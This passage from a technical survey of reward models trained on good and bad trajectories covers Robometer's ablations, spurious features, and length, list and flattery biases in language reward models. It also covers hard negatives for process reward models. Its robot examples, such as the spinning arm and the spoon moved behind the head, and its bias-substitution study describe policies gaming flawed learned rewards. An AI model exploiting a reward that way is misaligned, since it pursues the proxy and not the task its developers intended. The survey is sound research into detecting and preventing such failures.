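This preference loss resembles the Bradley-Terry loss, but u isn't the difference between two rewards. If the progress head gives a failure 0.9 and a success 0.8, the preference loss can still be close to zero, as long as u favours the success. When a policy trains on the reward, Robometer takes only one video as input and doesn't use the preference head. The comparisons can therefore improve the reward only through the hidden states that all three heads share. To choose the better of two videos, the network has to represent, for example,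 whether the marker ended up in the holder, which the progress head can also use.

### Three sources of pairs

Liang and colleagues trained Robometer on about a million recordings from 21 kinds of robot and from people. They built the trajectory pairs in three ways, without collecting new human comparisons.

The most direct pairs match a successful attempt with a failed one on the same instruction. The datasets that supply these pairs make up about 13% of the recordings, and nearly three quarters of those recordings come from simulators. In RoboArena, where evaluators had already scored partial success, the attempt with the higher score counts as better.

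Other pairs contain trajectories for two different tasks, and the one that matches the instruction counts as better. In half of these pairs, both trajectories come from the same dataset, so the model can't always identify the right video by its background or camera angle.

The remaining pairs contain a forward clip of a success and a rewound one, as in ReWiND. The two clips appear in random order, so the model can't infer the answer from their position.

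A failing robot may keep trying until time runs out, so a reward model could also identify failures by video length, much as T-REX's reward model relied on game length in Pong. Liang and colleagues therefore reduce every clip to eight frames, spaced evenly between a random start and end. Longer clips still have larger time gaps between frames, so some information about length may remain.

### What the comparisons and failures added

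The main test of the reward used recordings from three institutions, in scenes absent from the training data. Liang and colleagues ranked failed, partly successful and successful attempts at the same task by their final rewards and measured agreement with the true order using Kendall's tau, the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order. Tau is 1 for a perfect ranking and about 0 for a random one. If there are no ties, a tau of 0.64 means 82% of the pairs are in the right order.

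They ran the same ablation on LIBERO-90, a set of simulated household tasks. The reward models for this test learned from 1,709 successes on other LIBERO tasks, and the last version also learned from 1,929 failures. In the table, the reward gap is the average final reward of successes minus that of failures.

| Test | Training | Kendall's tau | Reward gap | Correlation with time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
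| Real scenes | Progress only | 0.31 | 0.08 | 0.93 |
| Real scenes | With comparisons | 0.54 | 0.24 | 0.95 |
| Real scenes | With comparisons and failures | 0.64 | 0.32 | 0.94 |
| LIBERO-90 | Progress only | 0.63 | 0.11 | 0.96 |
| LIBERO-90 | With comparisons | 0.74 | 0.22 | 0.90 |
| LIBERO-90 | With comparisons and failures | 0.92 | 0.46 | 0.98 |

On the real scenes, the progress-only model gave failures almost the same final reward as successes. Without ties, its tau of 0.31 means it ordered about 66% of the pairs correctly. Adding the comparisons raised this to 77%, and adding the failures raised it to 82%.

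The last column barely registers the improvement. It gives the correlation between reward and time in successful videos, a common test of progress models. A model whose reward rises with every frame, whatever the robot does, would do perfectly on this test and still give every failure full marks. (The appendix to *ROBOMETER* gives the progress-only model a lower average correlation of 0.81 on the real scenes. Nearly all of the difference comes from one set of 27 recordings, on which it scored 0.20.)

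Other experiments show the same mismatch. Liang and colleagues fine-tuned a plain Qwen3-VL on a dataset of robot failures and successes. Its correlation with time was 0.73, compared with 0.65 for Robometer, which was not fine-tuned on that data. But its tau was only 0.10, compared with Robometer's 0.44. In ReWiND, giving the model the position of every frame instead of only the first raised the correlation on new demonstrations from 0.79 to 0.85 but lowered the ranking score from 0.82 to 0.71. This was probably because the model could predict progress by counting frames. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026), a different group, also caution in their survey *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning* that tests of time order, preference accuracy and policy performance measure different properties.

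It is less clear how much of the first gain, from 0.31 to 0.54, comes from comparing trajectories. ReWiND shows that rewound clips and videos with the wrong instruction can also have absolute progress labels, so a progress-only model could learn from them too. The main text of *ROBOMETER* describes such labels for both kinds of clip, but the appendix limits the progress loss to successful trajectories and the final frame of attempts with a human score for partial success. The paper doesn't specify which altered clips the progress-only model trained on. If it trained on none, adding the comparisons also introduced rewound clips and mismatched instructions, so the gain combines the effects of a new loss and new data.

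Robometer's training set includes RoboReward's 45,000 examples, with their scores converted to progress labels. Liang and colleagues list these examples among the expert demonstrations, so the progress-only model may have learned from relabelled failures.

The second gain, from 0.54 to 0.64, is easier to interpret because most of the added failures have no progress labels, so a progress-only model couldn't have used them. The corresponding gain on LIBERO-90, from 0.74 to 0.92, is larger but less convincing, because Liang and colleagues made the LIBERO failures for both training and testing by replaying successes with random noise in the actions. The reward model may partly have learned to recognise jerky movement, a nuisance feature that D-REX's noisy trajectories can also introduce.

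Liang and colleagues also removed one kind of pair at a time from the full model's training data. On the real scenes, tau fell from 0.64 to 0.48 without rewound clips, to 0.56 without pairs from different tasks, and to 0.585 without pairs of better and worse attempts at the same task. Rewound clips thus mattered more than real differences in quality, though they may have helped through their progress labels as well as through the comparisons. The model trained without pairs of better and worse attempts should closely resemble the one trained without failures in the main ablation, which scored 0.54, so gaps of a few hundredths may mean little.

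When trained on the same data as RoboReward, Robometer reached a tau of 0.55, compared with 0.50 for the RoboReward model of the same size. With its own, much larger dataset, it reached 0.64, so more of its lead came from the data than from the training method. Tau also puts RoboReward at a disadvantage because the model has only five possible scores and so probably produces many ties, which lower tau even though they count as neither right nor wrong.

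### Comparing both videos at once

The preference head chose the better of two attempts 82.5% of the time on the real scenes. The progress head's tau implies about the same accuracy, 82%, although that head processes only one video at a time. The agreement is rough because the two tests used different samples of pairs, but it suggests that most of what the network learned from the comparisons also reached the reward.

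Liang and colleagues also tried the Bradley-Terry loss, which scores each video separately. This lowered tau on the real scenes from 0.64 to 0.33, hardly better than the progress-only model, though the reward gap was still 0.24. They suggest tau fell because separate scores have to be consistent across many batches of videos, and because the network can't compare the two videos directly when scoring them.

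The comparisons don't make up for a weak visual model. When Liang and colleagues replaced Qwen3-VL with a 500-million-parameter version of ReWiND's network and kept the preference and progress losses, tau fell to 0.01 on the real scenes and −0.14 on LIBERO-90.

### Training robots on the reward

For the main policy test, Liang and colleagues used reinforcement learning to steer π0, a pretrained robot policy, without changing its weights. The robot had to take a bowl out of a dish rack and put it on a cluttered table. After about 40 minutes of practice, its success rate rose from 20% to 85% with Robometer and to 55% with RoboReward. Each figure comes from 20 trials, so the robot succeeded 17 times with Robometer and 11 times with RoboReward. Two equally good policies would differ by at least that much about 8% of the time.

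The reward at each step was Robometer's progress estimate minus 1, except at the moment of success, when the 1 was not subtracted. A robot that hovers at a progress of 0.9 therefore receives a reward of −0.1 per step and gains nothing by delaying. This design requires progress labels with an absolute scale, and a Bradley-Terry reward has no such scale.

RoboReward's main problem in this test was false success signals. It gave the top score when the robot picked up the wrong object, which ended the attempt early and reinforced the mistake. During training, 45 of its 51 success signals were wrong, while all 18 of Robometer's were right. But Robometer has a separate head for detecting success, whereas Lee and colleagues designed RoboReward to score complete attempts, so the result doesn't isolate the benefit of trajectory comparisons.

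In a two-stage task, the robot had to put corn in a pot and then put the lid on. Robometer raised the success rate from 20% to 70%, again over 20 trials, but it stayed at 20% with RoboReward. The robot often dropped the corn beside the pot, and RoboReward counted this as success and moved on to the lid.

Lee and colleagues got better results with RoboReward in their own experiments, where they used its scores only at the end of each attempt. They also compared it with a human-supplied reward, and ran 20 trials per result.

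| Task | Before training | RoboReward | Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | Human reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move a toy monkey onto a towel | 5% | 50% | 10% | 75% |
| Open a drawer | 10% | 80% | 45% | 90% |

Liang and colleagues trained policies with the ablated versions of Robometer on only two simulated tasks, closing a drawer and closing a microwave. Over five training runs per version, the policies learned fastest with the version trained on comparisons and failures. The researchers chose these tasks because policies rewarded only for success eventually perform them almost perfectly, so the test measures how fast policies learn, not their final success rate.

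A reward model can also help without being used to train a policy. DreamZero generates short videos of the future together with the actions that lead to them. Liang and colleagues had it generate six futures at a time and used Robometer to pick one. When the task was to put a toy ice cream on the pink one of several plates, this selection raised the robot's successes from 2 to 7 out of 10. However, each choice took about 28 seconds, mostly to generate the futures.

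### Detecting failures

Liang and colleagues also used Robometer to detect failures in 100 recordings of a robot arm, 70 of which showed failed attempts. Their program raises an alarm when the progress estimates fall over a short window of frames, as they should after the robot drops or spills something. The table gives the F1 scores for both reward models, with Robometer in the last two columns. F1 combines the share of failures caught with the share of alarms that are correct, and its maximum is 1.

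| Task | RoboReward F1 | Robometer F1 | Failures caught | Successes passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move banana | 0.91 | 0.94 | 100% | 75% |
| Move mouse | 0.80 | 0.91 | 100% | 75% |
| Pour pebbles | 0.73 | 0.83 | 71% | 100% |
| Fold towel | 0.40 | 0.58 | 54% | 56% |
| Pull tissue | 0.57 | 0.76 | 73% | 50% |
| Put spoon | 0.73 | 0.73 | 57% | 100% |
| Stir pot | 0.95 | 0.90 | 82% | 100% |
| Overall | 0.74 | 0.81 | 77% | 70% |

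Because 70% of the attempts failed, raising an alarm on every recording would score an F1 of 0.82, slightly above Robometer's overall 0.81. The detection and false alarm rates are more informative than F1 here. Robometer caught 77% of the failures and raised false alarms on 30% of the successes, compared with 69% and 37% for RoboReward.

F1 also makes VLAC, an earlier reward model, look worse than it is. VLAC caught 95% of the failures but also flagged 90% of the successes as failures, and Liang and colleagues list its F1 as 0.16. That figure seems to measure how well VLAC identified successes. If F1 were calculated for failures, as it was for Robometer, VLAC's score would also be about 0.81.

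Robometer did worst on towel folding, where it caught barely half of the failures and flagged 44% of the successes as failures. Video alone may also not show the cause of some failures. Robometer gets no data on contact forces or grasp stability, so it can't detect that an object is slipping until the slip is visible.

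## Accurate rankings that produce failing policies

Robometer ranked most recordings in the right order, and robots also learned well from its rewards. But a reward model can order nearly every pair of test trajectories correctly and still lead to a policy that fails, because a contrastive loss favours any feature that separates good trajectories from bad ones.

### The score that minimises the loss

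Suppose a dataset contains equal numbers of good and bad trajectories. Write $p^+(\tau)$ for the probability of trajectory τ among the good ones and $p^-(\tau)$ for its probability among the bad ones. By Bayes' rule, the chance that τ came from the good set is

$$P(\text{good} \mid \tau) = \frac{p^+(\tau)}{p^+(\tau)+p^-(\tau)} = \sigma\Big(\log\frac{p^+(\tau)}{p^-(\tau)}\Big).$$

A binary classifier outputs σ(s), and its loss is lowest when this output equals the true probability. The best score is therefore the log ratio

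$$s^*(\tau) = \log\frac{p^+(\tau)}{p^-(\tau)}.$$

The score that minimizes the Bradley-Terry loss is also the log ratio, up to an arbitrary additive constant. If we draw one good and one bad trajectory at random and call them A and B without revealing which is which, the odds that A is the good one are $p^+(A)\,p^-(B)$ to $p^+(B)\,p^-(A)$. The logarithm of these odds is $s^*(A) - s^*(B)$.

Now suppose each trajectory has two independent features. A quality feature, such as a firm grip, appears in 80% of good trajectories and 20% of bad ones. A nuisance feature, such as bright light, appears in 90% of good trajectories and 30% of bad ones. Because the features are independent, their log ratios add. The quality feature contributes log(0.8/0.2) = 1.39 when present and −1.39 when absent, while the nuisance feature contributes log(0.9/0.3) = 1.10 when present and log(0.1/0.7) = −1.95 when absent.

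| Features present | Share of good trajectories | Share of bad trajectories | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 72% | 6% | 2.48 |
| Nuisance only | 18% | 24% | −0.29 |
| Quality only | 8% | 14% | −0.56 |
| Neither | 2% | 56% | −3.33 |

The trained reward model scores a weak grip in a bright room above a firm grip in a dark one. No other scores would give a lower loss on these data, so the problem isn't a failure of training. A test on held-out pairs wouldn't expose it either. Counting each tie as half correct, the model orders 90% of random good-bad pairs correctly, compared with 80% for one that uses only the grip. Selecting a model by test accuracy would therefore pick the worse reward.

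A policy that can easily produce both features will still end up with a firm grip. The nuisance feature causes harm when it is easier to produce than a firm grip, conflicts with quality, or can reach values far beyond those in the training data.

### What matching the pairs changes

Suppose the training program keeps only pairs in which both trajectories have the nuisance feature or both lack it. The feature's contribution then cancels in the difference between the two scores, and only the grip can lower the loss. If regularisation keeps unused weights at zero, the quality-only trajectory now scores 1.39 and the nuisance-only one −1.39. In this example, only 34% of random good-bad pairs match, so the program has less data to train on.

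HSRM already matches its pairs by problem, and Robometer's fixed number of frames partly matches videos by length.

Matching good and bad trajectories on a feature only stops the loss from rewarding its use. If a network already scores bright scenes higher when training starts, matched pairs won't correct this. The data would also need pairs labelled as ties, in which trajectories of equal quality differ in brightness, or pairs in which the bad trajectory is bright and the good one is dark. Matching also requires knowing which feature to match.

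### Three robots that learned the wrong thing

*Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) used three simulated tasks to show how badly an accurate reward model can fail. In Reacher, a two-jointed arm has to touch a target. In the other two, a robot feeds a person with a spoon or scratches an itch on their arm.

For each task they trained an expert policy on the true reward, then ran it with six levels of random action, from none to completely random, much as D-REX does with a cloned policy. This gave 324 trajectories. They paired every trajectory with every other one and labelled the resulting 52,326 pairs by the true reward. They then trained a small neural network on these labels with the Bradley-Terry loss to learn a reward, and trained a policy on that learned reward for a million steps. The test pairs came from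 60 other trajectories.

| | Reacher | Feeding | Itch scratching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on test pairs | 96.6% | 97.6% | 92.8% |
| Success with the learned reward | 10.0% | 60.3% | 1.3% |
| Success with the true reward | 82.7% | 99.0% | 97.0% |
| Learned reward of its own policy | 45.0 | 277.2 | 16.6 |
| Learned reward of the policy trained on the true reward | 3.4 | 124.0 | 10.3 |

The last two rows show that in all three tasks, the competent policy scored lower under the learned reward than the policy trained on that reward. The failed policies had therefore optimised their reward quite successfully, so poor optimisation doesn't explain their failure. In HalfCheetah, by contrast, the competent policy scored higher under the reward learned from the largest dataset, with 816 against 191 for the policy trained on it, so Tien and colleagues blame the reinforcement learning there rather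 than the reward.

The Reacher policy folded its arm and spun it as fast as it could. In the training data, joint speed was slightly correlated with the true reward, so the reward model learned a small positive weight on speed. This hardly mattered for the test trajectories, where speeds were moderate. But a spinning arm moves so much faster that, even with a small weight, the reward for speed exceeded any reward for touching the target. The same reward model correctly ranked a folded, motionless arm below a successful reach.

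In the feeding task, the robot moved the spoon past the person's mouth and behind their head. Let d be the spoon's signed distance from the mouth in centimetres, positive in front and negative behind. Most training trajectories approached from the front, where rewards of −d and −|d| are identical. But 10 centimetres behind the mouth, the first gives +10 and the second −10. The error arose because the the data didn't show that the relationship between d and reward reverses behind the mouth. The spoon's position does matter for feeding, so the error isn't due to a nuisance feature.

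Increasing the number of comparison pairs from 780 to 52,326 raised the success rate from 6% to 60% in feeding but only from 4% to 10% in Reacher, and the rate never exceeded 1.3% in itch scratching. All 52,326 pairs come from the same 324 trajectories, and more comparisons between them can't reveal behaviour that none of them contains.

### Distractors, label noise and hidden features

Removing irrelevant inputs, such as joint speeds and the target's coordinates, greatly improved results on Reacher, almost in proportion to the number removed. It didn't help on the feeding task, which is what we would expect if the signed distance is the main problem there.

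Noisy labels made the policies worse without lowering test accuracy much. One simulated user mislabelled fewer than 3% of the pairs, mostly those in which the two trajectories were almost equally good. Another made no mistakes but skipped any pair in which both trajectories were poor. Reward models trained on either user's labels were at least as accurate on the test pairs as one trained on perfect labels, but they led to far worse policies. In some runs, a model with a validation accuracy of 99.5% produced a worse policy than one with 98.5%.

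Tien and colleagues measured this mismatch in the feeding task with EPIC, a distance between two reward functions over a chosen set of states. On the reward model's training data, the reward learned from noisy labels was closer to the true reward than the one learned from perfect labels (0.136 against 0.165), but on the states that policies visited during training, the noisy-label reward was further away (0.164 against 0.130).

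Hiding a relevant feature from the reward model hurt performance the most. When the feeding reward model couldn't observe the food, the robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food, and it succeeded 4% of the time. A policy trained on the true reward succeeded 99% of the time, even though it couldn't observe the food either. With the food visible, the learned reward led to 97.3% success, compared with 60.3% in the main results. The improvement probably came from a larger reward network, which partly fixed the failure in feeding but didn't reliably help in Reacher.

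Two obvious remedies didn't work. To penalise the policy for leaving the reward model's training data, Tien and colleagues trained a classifier to distinguish that data from the policy's behaviour and subtracted a multiple of its estimate from the reward. The classifier's output is also an estimated log ratio with its own errors, and the policy exploited those too and did even worse. The other remedy was to sample ten trajectories from the current policy, add comparisons that included them, and refit the reward model, repeating this fifty times. Test error stayed very low, but the policies stayed poor. This was a preliminary test on one schedule, so it doesn't settle whether fresh comparisons can work, and Christiano and colleagues relied on them throughout.

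These results are only indirect evidence about the other methods in this report. The experiments used synthetic preferences and simulated robots, and they learned rewards with an ordinary Bradley-Terry loss and no additional contrastive loss. They did not test an outcome-based classifier like TW-CRL or a loss on hidden states like Nath and colleagues'. There is reason to expect similar failures, because these losses also favour whatever separates good trajectories from bad ones, and outcome labels often separate them more cleanly than human preferences do.

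### Breaking the correlation in control tasks

*Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (Chen, Toyer and Shkurti, 2024) is a small study of "reward confusion", in which a reward model relies on a feature that merely correlates with the real one. It uses six grid-world tasks, each built around a known false clue. In three of them, the agent carries a glass of water that ripples as it moves and settles when it stops. Successful agents stop at the goal, so calm water predicts success, even though an agent can calm the water by standing still anywhere. In the other three, a reward model can identify the goal by its usual position or colour during training but not in the test.

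Their method, IMPEC, picks the trajectory whose rank would give the most information about the reward network's weights. It then requests a few comparisons to place that trajectory in a sorted list, which establishes its order relative to every other trajectory there. This makes useful comparisons more likely, such as between an agent standing still at the goal and another standing still elsewhere. The water is calm in both, so its effect cancels, as in a matched pair.

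IMPEC had a higher average return than ordinary preference learning on all six tasks, with the largest gain in a task with lava to avoid (17.7 against 8.7). But five runs per task is weak evidence, and only one of the six differences had a p-value below 0.05. In a larger test, 2 of 25 runs failed with IMPEC and 6 of 25 without it. Ordinary preference learning became as consistent only with 1,500 comparisons, five times IMPEC's limit of 300. Chen and colleagues also kept label noise low, and one wrong answer during sorting can misplace a trajectory relative to many others.

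Asking people why they prefer a trajectory is more direct. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (2026) introduces ReCouPLe, which uses each stated reason as a direction in a space shared by trajectories and language. In the reported results, ReCouPLe shows significantly less confusion than earlier methods, and its learned rewards transfer to new tasks that share the same reasons. However, human labellers have to give reasons as well as preferences.

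### Length and style in language reward models

In language models, the equivalent of the bright room is often a long answer or a bulleted list. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) examined 2,500 pairs from the Skywork preference data, which many open reward models train on. When only one response used a list, people chose it 65.5% of the time. By itself, this gives lists an advantage of log(0.655/0.345), or 0.64 points.

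They then had a language model rewrite responses to exaggerate one feature at a time: length, lists, jargon, flattery or vagueness. On these pairs, the preference models chose the response with a list 89.5% of the time and the longer one 60.1% of the time. These rates are a poor measure of how strong a bias is, because when two responses are otherwise identical, even a tiny bonus for lists decides every comparison. Comparing the models with people is more informative. Across the five features, the reward models disagreed with the human majority 39.4% of the time on average. They disagreed on more than half of the pairs for jargon and vagueness, but only around 15% for lists, which people also liked.

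To reduce the biases, Bharadwaj and colleagues took pairs in which neither response had a given feature, added it to the rejected response, and fine-tuned the reward models on the edited pairs. Unlike matching, this can overcorrect. In the earlier example, 100 random pairs include 63 where only the good trajectory has the nuisance feature and 3 where only the bad one has it. Adding 60 pairs where only the bad trajectory has the feature cancels its advantage, and adding more than 60 teaches the reward model to penalise it.

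In their results, the reward models' average disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, with the biggest drops for vagueness (22.8 points) and jargon (17.1). But it rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for lists and from 40.6% to 44.4% for flattery. The original reward models had favored these two features no more than people did, so there was no excess preference to remove.

The same overcorrection occurs with length, on a larger scale. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) had five reward models compare a wrong answer to a school mathematics problem with a correct one that was either concise (171 words on average) or padded (477 words). An older model picked the correct answer more often when it was padded. Several of the newest models, whose developers had curated the data to remove the preference for length, picked the correct answer less often when it was padded,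 so a short wrong answer could beat a long correct one.

### Changing one attribute at a time

The methods so far need someone to name the nuisance feature. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) introduces Crome, which instead uses a language model to identify the attributes that make an answer good, such as accuracy or relevance. The language model then rewrites an answer to make one attribute better or worse while changing as little else as possible. Each rewrite is paired with the original answer, so it is known which of the two is better, and most accidental features should be roughly the same in both.

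Rewriting can still change style along with substance. Crome therefore adds neutral pairs, in which the same two answers appear under an unrelated question and count as a tie. With Δ for the difference between their scores, the tie loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{tie} = -\tfrac{1}{2}\big[\log\sigma(\Delta) + \log\sigma(-\Delta)\big].$$

The loss on a neutral pair is lowest, at 0.69, when the two scores are equal, and rises to 1.13 when they differ by 2. (The paper prints this term with the opposite sign, which would push the scores of tied answers apart.) Neither answer addresses the new question, so the reward model can no longer lower its loss by scoring the longer or better formatted one higher. The model could in principle learn to ignore style only when an answer is off-topic, so neutral pairs don't guarantee that style stops affecting the scores of relevant answers.

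With a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model and the Bradley-Terry loss, Crome scored 85.5% on RewardBench, a standard test of ranking accuracy. An ordinary reward model scored 79.1%, and RRM, an earlier method that also adds artificial pairs, scored 83.5%. Most of the gain over RRM came from safety questions, and Crome scored 3.3 points lower than RRM on difficult chat questions. Every version trained with neutral pairs had higher average accuracy than the version trained without them, both on RewardBench and on a set of prompts and answers altered without changing their meaning.

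Srivastava and colleagues also used the reward models to choose among 32 responses. GPT-4 judged Crome's choice better than the ordinary model's in 44.8% of cases and worse in 21.9%. Choosing among 32 responses is a harder test than ranking fixed pairs, because a larger sample is more likely to include a response that exploits a flaw in the reward. But the responses all come from a fixed policy, whereas reinforcement learning can move a policy towards responses it would never have written before, as happened with the spinning arm.

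Other methods change the representation. Fein and colleagues average the hidden states of padded correct answers, subtract the average for concise correct ones, and remove the resulting direction from every hidden state. Because all the answers are correct, the direction should mostly reflect length. In tests that selected one of 64 responses to each prompt, this cut the average correlation between reward and length from 0.10 to 0.04 on general questions. On mathematics problems, accuracy rose only from 62.1% to 62.8%.

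The same approach failed for flattery. When a user suggested a wrong answer, the five reward models preferred it between 24% and 63% of the time, even on questions they otherwise got right. Removing a direction for agreement also reduced agreement with users who were correct, or had other drawbacks. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) learns separate representations for causal and non-causal features. The resulting model's average reward hardly changed with answer length, and flattering phrases lowered its accuracy by less than two points.

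### Biases that move elsewhere

Removing one nuisance feature can make a policy exploit another. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with GRPO and subtracted up to 8 points of reward per 100 tokens. Average length fell from 204 to 170 tokens, as intended. But the policy's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, and its accuracy on TriviaQA, a test of factual questions, fell from 56% to 41%. Without the penalty, the same training left confidence and accuracy at their original levels. This is plausibly because hedging takes words and reward models already tend to favour confident answers. The experiment used a direct penalty on length, so it doesn't show whether matched or neutral pairs have the same side effect.

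Lamparth and colleagues also prove that no test on a fixed set of responses can detect this in general. They hold the test set, the reward model, the correction and the true reward constant, and change only the initial policy. Depending on that policy, the correction works cleanly, works while another bias grows, replaces one bias with another, or overcorrects. All test scores are identical in the four cases, even if the test includes each response's true reward.

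A length correction by Huang and colleagues (2025) shows this problem. It reduced the average correlation between reward and length across all prompts together from 0.32 to 0.04. But a policy or best-of-N sampler chooses among responses to the same prompt, and among those, all four of the newer reward models penalised length after the correction. In three of them, the penalty was stronger than their original bias for or against length.

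Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 studies of such corrections, none of which reported enough to rule out substitution. They recommend running each corrected reward model through best-of-N selection or a short round of reinforcement learning, with at least two different starting policies, and measuring changes in length, confidence and flattery as well as correctness. These tests can only rule out a shift to the features they measure.

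## How the cases compare

Methods for training reward models on good and bad trajectories differ in where the ranking of trajectories comes from and in what the loss leaves undetermined. The table compares seven of them. The last column records whether researchers trained a policy on the learned reward, not how well the policy performed.

| Method | Source of the order | Where the contrast acts | Human preferences | What fixes the absolute scale | Policy trained |
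|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T-REX | Ranking of whole demonstrations | Scores | A ranking, usually taken from the true reward | Nothing | Yes |
| TW-CRL | Success or failure | Scores | None | Labels between −1 and 1 | Yes |
| SDP | Assumption that random behaviour earns the minimum | Scores | 48 to 7,500 comparisons, mostly simulated | Zero labels, in pre-training only | Yes |
| CLARIFY | Answered and skipped comparisons | Embedding used to choose pairs | 200 to 1,000 comparisons, mostly simulated | Nothing | Yes |
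| Nath and colleagues | Check of the final answer | Hidden states and scores | Only for conversation | Nothing | Yes, in mathematics |
| HSRM | Check of the final answer | Scores | None | Nothing | No |
| Robometer | Outcomes, wrong instructions, rewound videos | Hidden states, through a preference head | No new ones | Progress labels from 0 to 1 | Yes |

Every method with an absolute scale gets it from numerical targets, not from comparisons between trajectories. Zhang and colleagues similarly argue in their survey of robot rewards that a ranking defines progress only relatively, so developers have to convert it into a number before a policy can use it.

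The three methods that contrast internal vectors all need a second loss to produce the reward. The cases use human preferences mainly where no program can check the result, as in walking or conversation.

### Three gains that arrive together

Adding failed attempts to a dataset can improve a reward model by increasing the number of training pairs, by exposing the model to behaviour that successful attempts don't contain, and, in some methods, by helping to score the steps within a trajectory. Most studies change at least two of these factors at once.

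Li and Zhu varied only the number of GSM8K training problems. Going from 25 problems to 500 raised HSRM's accuracy in picking one of eight solutions from 83.4% to 86.2% and its within-problem AUROC from 0.612 to 0.716. Even 25 problems can supply up to 25,600 pairs, so the variety of problems probably mattered more than the number of pairs.

The clearest ablation of failure data is Robometer's, where Liang and colleagues added failed recordings without changing the loss and the rankings improved. Outside reward modelling, *How much do LLMs learn from negative examples?* (2025) varied the numbers of right and wrong answers separately when training a model on multiple-choice questions. Going from 64 to 128 wrong answers raised accuracy by nearly 15 points, while doubling the right ones raised it by less than 1 point on average.

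The effect of denser scores is harder to isolate, because a denser reward usually differs in other ways too. TW-CRL's ablation with constant labels doesn't isolate it, since both versions label every step. The Countdown experiments by Shah and colleagues come closer, because exact step rewards helped the policy while noisy learned ones hurt it.

Liang and colleagues saw something similar when they trained a robot arm offline on a mixture of expert and noisy recordings. RoboReward scored every frame on its five-point scale, but the resulting policies did about as well as those rewarded only for success. With Robometer's finer scores, the success rate was on average 2.4 times that of the best alternative. Robometer also worked best with a discount factor of 0.9, the lowest they tried, probably because a policy with useful rewards along the way doesn't need to look as far ahead.

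These ablations don't show whether the same effort would have been better spent on human labels. A test of that would put equal effort into collecting failed attempts and extra comparisons, then train the same reward model on each set. The comparison between T-REX and the system of Ibarz and colleagues isn't such a test, because the two had demonstrations of very different quality. It does give an idea of how much labeling time is at stake. The 3,400 labels in the Ibarz system would take a person about three to five hours at the three to five seconds per comparison that Christiano and colleagues recorded.

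Automatically labelled failures can also take time to collect. SDP's 50,000 random steps take very little time in simulation, but a real robot taking ten steps per second would need 83 minutes. In that time, a person could make between 1,000 and 1,700 comparisons.

### Easy and hard negatives

A reward model learns only that a robot arm should move when the bad trajectory shows an arm that never moves. A near miss, such as a math solution with one wrong sign, can teach the model to detect sign errors. But people mislabel near misses more often because they are harder to tell apart from good trajectories.

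Automatic checks have a related problem, because selecting hard negatives concentrates their errors. Suppose a language model writes 60 correct and 40 incorrect solutions, and the checker rejects all the incorrect ones and 5% of the correct ones. Then 3 of the 43 negatives, or 7%, are correct solutions. Suppose a developer then keeps only the negatives that an existing reward model scores highly. If 90% of correct solutions and 10% of incorrect ones score that high, an average of 2.7 mislabelled negatives and 4 genuine ones remain, so about 40% of the remaining negatives are mislabelled.

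Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models*, measured how harder pairs affect a process reward model, which scores each step of a solution. Their starting model, with 7 billion parameters, accepted 69% of the incorrect steps in PRMBench, a test of step-by-step judgement. They fine-tuned it with the Bradley-Terry loss on pairs of possible next steps for the same partial solution. About 26,000 pairs came from existing human step labels. Their method, PRISM, raised the total to about 220,000 by using later steps of a solution as negatives, such as stating the roots of a quadratic equation before doing the algebra.

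They then sorted the pairs by how much higher the reward model scored the good step than the bad one, and trained on the pairs with the largest gaps first. The table shows one such run.

| Training stage (gap between the two scores) | Incorrect steps accepted | Correct steps rejected | PRMBench score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 69.3% | 4.3% | 65.5 |
| 0.7 to 1.0 | 65.6% | 5.4% | 66.4 |
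| 0.5 to 0.7 | 62.4% | 6.3% | 67.2 |
| 0.3 to 0.5 | 56.6% | 8.2% | 68.0 |
| 0.1 to 0.3 | 49.0% | 11.0% | 68.2 |

The harder pairs made the reward model reject more correct steps as well as more incorrect ones. Because the stages ran in sequence, the table doesn't separate the effect of difficulty from that of longer training. The extra examples weren't enough by themselves. In another ablation, a model trained on 132,000 pairs with an ordinary classification loss still accepted 67.0% of incorrect steps, compared with 47.1% for one trained in stages with the pairwise loss.

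PRISM's use of later steps as negatives may be one reason the model rejected more correct steps. A later step can be true, so the model may learn to penalize a solver who validly skips ahead. After three stages of training, the model found the first error in 58.5% of flawed solutions to ProcessBench's olympiad problems (up from 54.6%) but accepted only 72.6% of sound ones (down from 85.5%). The combined score fell from 66.7 to 64.8. GSM8K was the only one of the benchmark's four problem sets where results improved, and the gain was small.

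Agrawal and colleagues consider accepting a wrong step the worse error, and support this with a calculation about best-of-N sampling. Suppose a share p of solutions is correct, and the reward model accepts a share α of the wrong ones and rejects a share β of the right ones. If it picks at random among the solutions it accepts, then with many samples the chance of a correct pick approaches

$$\frac{p(1-\beta)}{p(1-\beta) + (1-p)\,\alpha}.$$

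If α is zero, the limit is 1 for any β below 1, so false rejections only increase the number of samples needed. When α is above zero, they also lower the limit. As a rough illustration, if p = 0.5 and the step error rates applied to whole solutions, the limit would rise from 58% for the original model to 65% for the one trained on 132,000 pairs. It would have reached 67% if the trained model hadn't also begun to reject more correct steps.

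PRISM discards pairs in which the bad step outscores the good one as too difficult to learn from. Some of them are probably mislabelled. *Principled Data Selection for Alignment* (2025) also treats a large gap in the wrong direction as a possible sign of a bad label, although such gaps didn't reliably identify difficult examples in its tests. But a wrong step that outscores a right one is also a clear case of the bias that Agrawal and colleagues wanted to remove, so the filter also discards useful negatives.

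A 1.5-billion-parameter language model solved 42.5% of GSM8K problems when trained on the stricter reward model's scores, compared with 31.2% when trained with the original reward model. Its score rose only from 14.2% to 15.8% on MATH-500 and fell from 5.0% to 4.0% on olympiad problems.

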